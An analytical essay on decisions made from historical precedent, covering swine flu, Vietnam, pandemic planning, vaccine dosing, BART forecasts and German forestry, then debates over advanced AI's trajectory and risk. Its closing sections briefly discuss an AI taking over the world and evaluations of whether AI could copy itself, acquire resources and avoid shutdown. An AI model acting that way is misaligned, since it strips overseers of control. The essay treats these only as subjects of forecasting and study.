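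The 1976 swine flu virus was related to the 1918 virus and spread between people, and the population had little immunity to it. Unlike in 1918, doctors had antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, which had killed many of the earlier victims, and the new virus seemed to have died out after infecting a single camp. Its severity was unclear because no laboratory test could measure it. Listing these similarities, differences and unknowns would have shown that 1918 provided evidence of how bad a swine flu pandemic could be, but hardly any evidence of how likely one was.

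The method also applies to the American decision to fight in Vietnam. In July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send many more troops to South Vietnam, whose government was losing to communist forces backed by the North. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared holding back to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Others thought of Korea, where American troops had driven back a communist invasion in 1950.

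George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam in a memo the previous October. South Korea had a stable government and people who were willing to fight, while South Vietnam's government kept changing and its people were exhausted by twenty years of war. The United States had fought in Korea with United Nations authorisation and the support of dozens of countries, but it would be largely alone in Vietnam. North Korea had invaded openly with an army, whereas North Vietnam was infiltrating fighters gradually. These differences all affected whether American troops could win. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better precedent.

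Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then compared the French and American positions in a memo. He pointed out that France had been a colonial power with little support at home, and concluded that its defeat was weak evidence about American prospects. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so a list of differences can also help someone dismiss an unwelcome precedent. A difference matters only if there is a reason to think it would change the outcome. Ball's doubt that any Western army could win a guerrilla war in Vietnam didn't depend on whether the army belonged to a colonial power.

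Leaders may also choose a policy first and find an analogy to justify it afterwards. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues against this explanation in *Analogies at War* (1992), because officials used the same analogies in private as in public. He thinks the Korean analogy had the most influence, since it can explain how the United States fought in Vietnam as well as why. Fear of another Munich would have supported harsher options too, such as invading North Vietnam. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and Johnson's advisers chose gradual escalation partly to avoid a repeat. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the advisers had reason to fear war with China even without the analogy.

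Johnson announced that he would raise the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. By 1969 there were more than 540,000. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war.

### Britain's plans for a pandemic

The British government's 2019 risk assessment included two main scenarios for a new outbreak. In one, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a disease modelled on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, infected 2,000 people and killed 200. Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios, with more than 225,000 deaths in Britain by June 2023.

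In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid arrived.

Both scenarios led planners to neglect ways of stopping a pandemic. In the influenza scenario, they assumed that huge numbers of people would fall ill, and in the SARS scenario, that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. As a result, nobody had prepared to test people and trace their contacts on the scale of a pandemic.

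Each scenario was a fair summary of its precedent. SARS killed nearly 10% of the people known to have caught it, but people without symptoms seldom spread it, so health workers could find and isolate most cases. Other coronaviruses infect nearly everyone and cause common colds. Biologists knew of no reason a new coronavirus couldn't spread like a cold and still be dangerous. A coronavirus may even have caused the 1889 pandemic, which killed about a million people.

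That argument uses only facts that scientists knew before 2020, though it is easier to make with hindsight. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett rejects several witnesses' claim that Covid was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but thinks officials should also have considered that a new disease could spread as widely.

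Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that planning for everything was unreasonable. Her unit lacked the staff for many pandemic scenarios, so the system relied on general capabilities that people could adapt in an emergency. This is a fair point about individual diseases, since Hallett cites an estimate that about 750,000 unknown animal viruses could infect people. But diseases spread by only a few main routes, such as air, touch, blood and insects. Planning for each route, as several scientists recommended to the Inquiry, would take much less work than planning for each virus.

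Hallett also wants planners to give less weight to how likely a disaster is. That seems right when the estimates are poor, but planners can't ignore likelihood altogether because there are too many unlikely disasters to prepare for each one. It makes more sense to look for preparations that would help in several of them. Large-scale testing, for example, could be useful against many diseases.

The Inquiry doesn't establish how many lives a better plan would have saved. South Korea is a suggestive comparison. After MERS, another coronavirus, spread through its hospitals in 2015, the country expanded its testing and contact-tracing systems, which it used effectively in 2020. But South Korea was also preparing for something like its last outbreak, which happened to be a better guide to the 2020 pandemic.

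### Delaying the second vaccine dose

In December 2020, Britain had two Covid vaccines but too few doses, and infections were rising fast. The trials of the Pfizer vaccine had tested two doses given three weeks apart. On 30 December, the government announced that people would wait up to 12 weeks for their second dose so that more people could get their first sooner.

The argument combined arithmetic with general knowledge of immunity. Suppose two doses protect 95% of people and everybody is equally at risk. Giving ten doses to five people, two each, then protects 4.75 people on average. Giving one each to ten people protects more if a single dose is more than 47.5% effective. *Shooting at a Moving Target* gives an estimate of 92.6% for the first Pfizer dose, calculated from the trial data. The trial's headline figure of 52% was also above the threshold, even though it included infections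 from the first days after the injection, before immunity could develop.

People are not equally at risk, which makes the comparison closer. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, give the example of a million doses. The government could give two each to the 500,000 people over 90, with 80% protection, or one each to the million people over 87, with 50%. If the younger half has *r* times the risk of the older half, spreading the doses more widely is better when

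0.5 × (1 + *r*) > 0.8,

so *r* has to be more than 0.6. That is plausible for people only a few years younger, but not for healthy people of 30.

The main objection was that no Pfizer trial had measured how well one dose worked after three weeks. The American drug regulator called such changes premature, and some scientists feared that partial immunity would help the virus evolve resistance. *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose* (Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar debate in the United States. The United States and most of Europe kept to the tested schedule. Canada later chose an interval of 16 weeks.

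Immunologists knew from other vaccines that protection rarely disappears within weeks and that a longer gap often makes the second dose work better. There was already some trial evidence of this for the AstraZeneca vaccine. The decision to delay Pfizer's second dose went further beyond the data, but the margin for error was wide, because protection would have had to fall by about half within three months for the delay to protect fewer people. Like the physicists who showed that a bomb couldn't ignite the air, the advisers needed only to know which of two quantities was larger, in this case the number of people protected with the delay or without it.

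Later evidence mostly supported them. In one study, people over 80 who waited longer for their second Pfizer dose had an antibody response 3.5 times as strong as those who waited less. Keeling and colleagues used a model of the English epidemic to estimate that a three-week interval would have led to about 38,400 more hospital admissions and 4,600 more deaths by September 2021. When they also assumed that the shorter interval gave weaker protection against infection, the estimates rose to 56,600 and 7,400.

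These are model results, and nobody ran the alternative policy. Keeling and colleagues assumed that people and the government would have behaved the same way even with many more patients in hospital, but people would probably have been more careful, which would have reduced the difference. The delay became less attractive when the Delta variant arrived, because one dose protected less well against it. In May 2021, the government shortened the interval to eight weeks.

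### Forecasting passengers for a new railway

When San Francisco's regional railway, BART, was about to open in 1972, no American city had built a new subway system since the 1920s. The economist Daniel McFadden saw BART as a chance to test whether a theory of individual choice could predict how many people would use something new.

Planners usually relied on gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. As McFadden explains in the magazine ACCESS, such a model loses details like whether someone has a car, and can hardly predict the effect of a new kind of transport. He instead assumed that each person picks the option that suits them best. Each way of getting to work receives a score *V*, which depends on its cost, travel time and so on, and the probability that someone chooses option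 *i* is

*P*ᵢ = e^(*V*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*V*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the options that person has.

The team estimated the scores from the choices 771 workers made before they could use BART. In one version of the model, an extra minute of walking lowered the score of a bus journey by 0.069, and an extra minute on the bus lowered it by 0.026. Ten more minutes of walking therefore halved the odds of taking the bus instead of driving, and deterred people about as much as 27 more minutes on the bus. To forecast BART's share, the researchers treated it as another option with its own times and costs. Like the structural models that economists built in response to Lucas, this approach depends on people's tastes staying the same when their options change.

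The official forecast was that BART would carry 15% of trips to work. McFadden reports that his team predicted 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The team's forecast is famous for its accuracy, but the model did worse when tested on a sample of workers interviewed after BART had opened. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) reports that the model predicted 7.5% of them would walk to a station and take the train, but only 0.6% did. When workers who reached BART by car or bus are included, the predicted share was 12.3% and the actual share was 6.8%.

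Train then removed the option of walking to BART, along with the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. BART's predicted share was now 6.3% and its actual share 6.2%. The figures for cars and buses in McFadden's table in ACCESS (2002) also match this second calculation. The famous forecast therefore seems to leave out the part of the model that failed, which the researchers could identify only after BART had opened. McFadden admits that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated how far people would walk.

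Even at 12.3%, the model was an improvement on the official forecast. But a base rate might have done as well. According to Melvin Webber, also writing in ACCESS, BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects attract 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast on average, and reducing BART's forecast by that much gives about 125,600. Planners in 1972 didn't have those data, some of which may come from BART itself. Unlike a base rate, McFadden's method could also help planners decide whether to add parking at the stations or more buses to them, once it had better data on walking.

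### The German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber. They worked out how much wood a standard tree contained at each age, then calculated how much they could cut each year without running out. Later foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single fast-growing species, usually Norway spruce, so that real forests came to resemble the ones assumed in the calculations.

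James Scott tells this story in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). The first crop grew very well, and foresters in many other countries copied the method. A spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the problems became obvious only with the second crop. Scott cites a 20% to 30% loss in timber production over two or three generations of pure spruce. He explains that the first trees had lived on rich soil left by the old forest. Clearing dead wood and undergrowth removed nutrients and the homes of birds and insects, and storms and pests could destroy large areas of identical trees.

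The foresters' arithmetic was correct, but their model treated a forest as a stock of timber and left out what kept the trees growing. They removed parts of the forest whose purpose they didn't know, and for decades every measurement seemed to confirm that they were right.

Scott's account is probably too simple. Many of the woods the foresters took over were in poor condition because people had overcut them, grazed animals in them and raked up fallen leaves for use on farms. Raking removes nutrients, so the older customs may have caused some of the later decline. Historians still disagree about how serious Germany's timber shortage was, but the foresters did turn a lot of poor land into productive forest.

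Some of the criticism of single-species planting came from scientific foresters themselves, including the Bavarian Karl Gayer, who argued for mixed forests in 1886. The evidence that planting a single species raises the risk of disaster has proved stronger than the evidence that it reduces average growth. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce stands on long-term plots in central Europe were growing about 10% faster than in 1960, probably because of a warmer climate and more nitrogen from pollution. But from 2018 to early 2021, Germany lost about half a million hectares of trees, mostly conifers, largely to drought and bark beetles.

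Scott was also looking for state plans that failed, so his example shows how a simplified model can go wrong, but not how often that happens.

### When people can change course

These cases differ in how soon anyone could see a mistake, how easily they could correct it and who suffered in the meantime.

| Decision | Time until results were clear | Could people change course? | Who bore most of the risk |
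|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | Months | Yes, but not for those already vaccinated | People who had the vaccine |
| Vietnam war | Months to years | Yes, but it became harder as the war grew | Soldiers and Vietnamese civilians |
| British pandemic plans | Unknown until a pandemic came | Only slowly, during the emergency | Old, ill and poorer people |
| Delayed second doses | Weeks | Yes | People waiting for a second dose |
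| BART | Years, after construction | Hardly, except for services and fares | Taxpayers |
| Spruce forests | About a century | Only over decades | Villagers and later generations |

The expected harm from a policy is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the harm it would then do each month, times the number of months until someone corrects it. Suppose a new policy has a 30% chance of being wrong and would cause 100 deaths a month if it is. If officials would take two months to notice and reverse it, the expected loss is 60 deaths, but if they would take two years, it is 720. How confident officials need to be in the argument for a policy therefore depends partly on how quickly they would correct a mistake.

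This makes the case for delaying second doses stronger than it would be on the immunology alone. Health officials were already tracking infections among vaccinated people, and anyone whose second dose was delayed could still get that dose. A trial would have taken months, during the worst wave of the epidemic. The swine flu programme could have had a similar advantage if officials had made the vaccine in the summer and decided in the autumn whether to use it.

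Fast feedback doesn't help if nobody is willing to act on it. Johnson received discouraging reports from Vietnam throughout the war, but each increase in troops made withdrawal look more like defeat. When feedback is slow, it is safer to try a new method on a small scale. If the foresters had planted spruce on only a fifth of their land, a 25% loss there would have reduced total production by about 5%.

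Officials also weigh the blame they might receive. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that after a pandemic, no politician could tell voters that the odds had seemed too low to act on. Fear of being blamed for doing nothing therefore pushed the government towards vaccination, whatever the exact odds. In 2020, fear of blame pushed vaccine advisers towards keeping the tested schedule, because a regulator who followed it could hardly be blamed for the people who died waiting for a first dose.

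The German foresters had even less reason to worry about being wrong. The state received its timber income during their careers. Villagers lost grazing and firewood almost at once, and the poor second crop hurt people who had not yet been born.

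## The dispute over AI's long-run effects

The German foresters' mistake took most of a century to become clear. People deciding how much to fear or hope from advanced AI also have to choose a way of reasoning before results can show which one works. They may have to act long before anyone knows whose forecast was right, and if the worst forecasts are right, nobody will be left to learn from the outcome.

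### Hanson's growth record and Yudkowsky's feedback loop

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blog about how suddenly AI might overtake people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have enormous effects. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

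Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he had described the last two million years as three eras of roughly steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and then 60 times faster with industry, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*. If the world economy now doubles every 15 years, another 60- to 250-fold increase in the growth rate would make it double every three weeks to three months. In 2008, Hanson guessed that the new doubling time would be a week to a month.

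Precedent doesn't always favour the status quo. The historical record Hanson used implied that change would come faster than almost anyone else expected, but that many people would share in it. Farming and industry had spread widely because others could copy them, and he thought information now leaks even more easily.

Hanson also had a precedent for a small team that uses its tools to build better tools. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to do this in 1962. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

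The comparison astonished Yudkowsky because Engelbart's tools never changed the brains that designed them. In *The Weak Inside View*, he accepts that past cases are the best guide to problems that closely resemble them. When the underlying causes change, he thinks people can only work out what the new causes imply, and should draw rough conclusions without numbers. His example is Moore's law, which human engineers had kept going with brains that ran at a constant speed. If minds a million times as fast took over, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten years. He finds it absurd to expect that chip speeds would still double only every 18 months, which would make chips about a hundred times faster over that decade.

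His central argument was an early form of the feedback argument, which a simple equation can make more precise:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵏ

Here *y* is an AI's ability, *t* is time, and *k* is how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and an ability that starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If *k* is 0.5, it reaches only 36, and if *k* is 2, it becomes infinite after one unit. Yudkowsky didn't expect literal infinity, since physics sets limits. But he thought it would be an odd coincidence if a machine that redesigned itself landed on exactly the value that gives exponential growth. He thought its improvement would more likely peter out or accelerate sharply.

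Hanson answered that economists see this coincidence all the time. Dozens of factors speed one another up while others hold them back, and the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps. Someone who models only two factors that help each other can easily predict infinite growth. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about chips. Engineers already used computers to design the next generation, and they needed more of this help each time just to keep up the old pace.

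Hanson also calculated that an AI would need about 60 doublings to grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that even a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a comparison superficial. Hanson said that no feature is superficial in itself. A hammer's colour is irrelevant to somebody carrying it but not to somebody hanging it on a wall. He trusted the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them for decades, and he thought people should try new ideas on familiar subjects before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed.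 Hanson conceded that some observers would not have had enough evidence. Yudkowsky added that growth economists had only studied humans.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had each found a real weakness in the other's method. Hanson's series contains only two measured jumps, and he gave it a 25% to 50% chance of not continuing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he admits that such a theory is less accurate and less testable than one in physics. Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether *k* is above 1, which nobody could measure. He also declined to give a date, and as one of his readers complained, a prediction without a date can always come true later.

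### How the debate has aged

Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote an AI that could match those brains, which now looks like the wrong order. Yudkowsky expected the breakthrough to come mostly from deep insights into how intelligence works, which a small team might have. Companies have instead spent huge sums training large networks on lots of data.

The evidence so far favours Hanson on the question that most divided him and Yudkowsky. Developers now train models on text that other models produce, and some publish models for anyone to build on, although Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned. Progress has also been fairly public, and rival companies have stayed close together. Anthropic's November record on Epoch's index, for example, was only five points above OpenAI's.

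Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality. He argued that an AI with human-like skill at a job such as biology research would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs, and the strongest systems today are general ones. METR also found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which is a first sign of the feedback he described, though a doubled pace is far from the leap he had in mind. Neither man's main claim has been fully tested, because people still direct the research.

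History can also help check a causal theory, rather than supply a trend to extrapolate. *Phase transitions and AGI* uses the growth record this way. In the model it discusses, larger populations produce more technology, which supports larger populations, so growth accelerates. This acceleration ended when population growth slowed, but the model implies that it will resume if AI can replace human labour. The post accepts that the growth record alone is a fairly weak reason to expect this within a century. Its argument combines Hanson's evidence with Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning, and seems better than either alone, provided that AI can substitute for people.

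### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, use more recent precedents. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to absorb it gradually and keep control of it, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. AI's effects could still be large on their view, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal".

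The main argument of *AI as Normal Technology* is about the time between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's slides of the same title distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the spread of those products. With language models, the product might be a code editor. A few individuals then use it to make simple apps, but organisations and habits take much longer to adapt. Factories similarly took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the work around them.

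The precedent of slow adoption has a known cause, so we can look for places where that cause might be absent. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly because mistakes are serious and regulators oversee them. An AI company can use its own new model the day it is ready, and it already employs people who know how to use it. The argument from slow adoption is therefore weakest in AI research, where the feedback argument applies, and stronger for AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

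In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, the two computer scientists acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They are also uneasy about readers who came round to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5. They suggest that if one product can change someone's mind about the whole course of AI, that person didn't have much evidence to begin with.

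Their essay does make some testable predictions, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, singles out these two predictions as open to refutation. The forecasting prediction is already in doubt. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, although a separate contest between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters ended in a tie.

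The same critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but he objects that the more important question is whether AI might eventually change human life more than any earlier technology. Both sides could be right, since a technology can spread at an ordinary pace for ten years and still eventually have unprecedented effects.

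### Failed alarms and burst bubbles

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about reference classes on a mailing list as early as 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky called outside views "fast and cheap" but thought they worked only when people had already tried much the same thing a dozen times. In his reply, Hanson (2005) proposed a reference class for unprecedented events, made up of past cases where somebody predicted an event and said nothing like it had happened before.

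In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) responds to claims that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade by collecting earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would destroy European civilisation. Shortly after the Second World War, H.G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and unavoidable. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war.

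Mueller's list is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is weak evidence against a 10% risk. Even if he had 20 independent cases, all 20 would be false alarms about one time in 20 if 14% of such alarms were correct. His cases are far from independent, because most of them are about another world war. Some alarms may have failed because people acted on them. Such a list also can't include an alarm about extinction that came true, although, as Thomas argues, survival is still some evidence of low risk.

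Not all of these prophets reasoned from first principles. The historian Arnold Toynbee, another of Mueller's examples, extrapolated from a trend. He observed that each recent great war had been worse than the one before and concluded that the Second World War was not the climax.

It is hard to make the class much larger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no fear in the early Industrial Revolution that technology would end the world. The closest earlier match it finds is Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, but they were waiting for Christ to bring a permanent utopia. Adding them gives more cases but less similar ones. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a blogger who did something like this, putting the idea of an intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world" and giving that class a success rate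 of zero. Hanson also argues from precedent, but his class of growth jumps gives a very different answer.

Investment offers far more cases. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a large physical build-out, as AI does with its data centres. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, in which share prices typically fell 58% within three years of their peak. They then adjust for the details of AI's case. As in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies devoted to the new technology, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But unlike earlier builders, AI companies have so far not built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143% of the yearly cost of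 the data centres now in service. To cover the cost of those planned for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total.

*Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares AI with canals, railways and fibre optics, where investors lost fortunes on assets that often proved useful later. This is a sensible use of a base rate, but it concerns investors' returns rather than AI's long-run effects. British bicycle makers went bust in the 1890s, but people still ride bicycles. A crash in AI shares would slow development by making money scarce, but it would hardly show that the technology was unimportant or safe.

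In his October 2026 essay *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze objects to historical analogies in general, arguing that they console people and hide what is new. Kedrosky's experience partly supports this objection. He had named government as one of four forces behind the boom, but was still surprised by how closely AI became entangled with government. Yet an analogy can console people and still be accurate. Frightening analogies can also hide new facts, as the comparison with 1918 did for the swine flu committee. Tooze's objection is a reason to list the differences before relying on an analogy, as Neustadt and May recommend, but not to abandon analogies.

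### Estimates of the risk

The 2022 forecasting tournament is the best record of how much people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For any catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%.

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%, about eight times as high. But for nuclear war, the experts' median was also more than seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%), and people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about all of them. Some of the gap over AI therefore probably comes from a general attitude to unlikely disasters, though one reader of the results thought the disagreement was mostly about whether to take an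 outside view of AI, which relies on base rates, or an inside view, which relies on causal arguments.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. The way a question is asked can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. Experts are probably less affected, but nobody had tested by how much.

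Despite the rewards for persuasion, few participants changed their minds. Some blamed the format, because they had to debate in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. But a later study suggests that better discussion isn't enough. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the range to look for the source of their disagreement. Neither group moved much. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics ended with 0.12%.

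Forecasters' track records so far do little to settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-run risks. This is to be expected, because the people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so the outcomes could hardly favour one group over the other.

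They may not disagree much about dates either. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, although superforecasters had been much less worried than experts in 2022, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel only partly overlapped with the 2022 group, was asked a different question, and answered before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace.

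Such dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which makes them a poor basis for a plan.

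### Acting before the evidence is in

Companies already have to choose between waiting for results and acting on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration that applies whether the company observes a speed-up or only expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

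There is a good case for a rule like this. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that waits six months for proof will make what used to be a year's progress while it waits. Premature precautions take money and time, but the company can relax them later. The break-even rule therefore favours acting on a fairly uncertain forecast when delay is dangerous and the response is reversible.

The weakness of acting on an expectation is that outsiders can't check it and a company can adjust it to suit itself. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company acted early because of a forecast or late, after the evidence had appeared. The company also didn't reason purely from first principles, since it relied on a rate of progress, which is a trend.

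Sarma and colleagues recommend making plans that don't depend on which forecast is right. Military planners prepare for a surprise attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could do the same for a rapid advance in AI. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, the same question Alexander asked about the swine flu programme. In the paper's two examples, planners would need to revise assumptions of slow progress if AI could complete several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

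### Observations that would favour each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if models kept improving on tests while most industries took decades to change, and if the speed-up in AI research levelled off as other work became the bottleneck. It would lose support if organisations that had always been slow to adopt technology handed important decisions to AI within a year or two.

Hanson's growth record would look more useful if the world economy began to grow far faster than in any decade of the industrial era, with many companies and countries sharing the gains. Yudkowsky's argument would look stronger if one developer pulled steadily ahead of its competitors by using its own models, and if each advance came sooner than the last without a matching increase in computing power or staff. If AI did nearly all the research for several years and progress stayed at a constant pace,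 that would count heavily against his argument.

People who agree on what an observation means can still have very different estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose an event is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. After seeing the event, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should raise it to about 4%, and someone who had put it at 6% should raise it to about 20%. Both have responded correctly, and the gap between their estimates has grown from 5 percentage points to 16.

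The participants in the 2024 study looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, which was roughly 20 percentage points, by about one percentage point.
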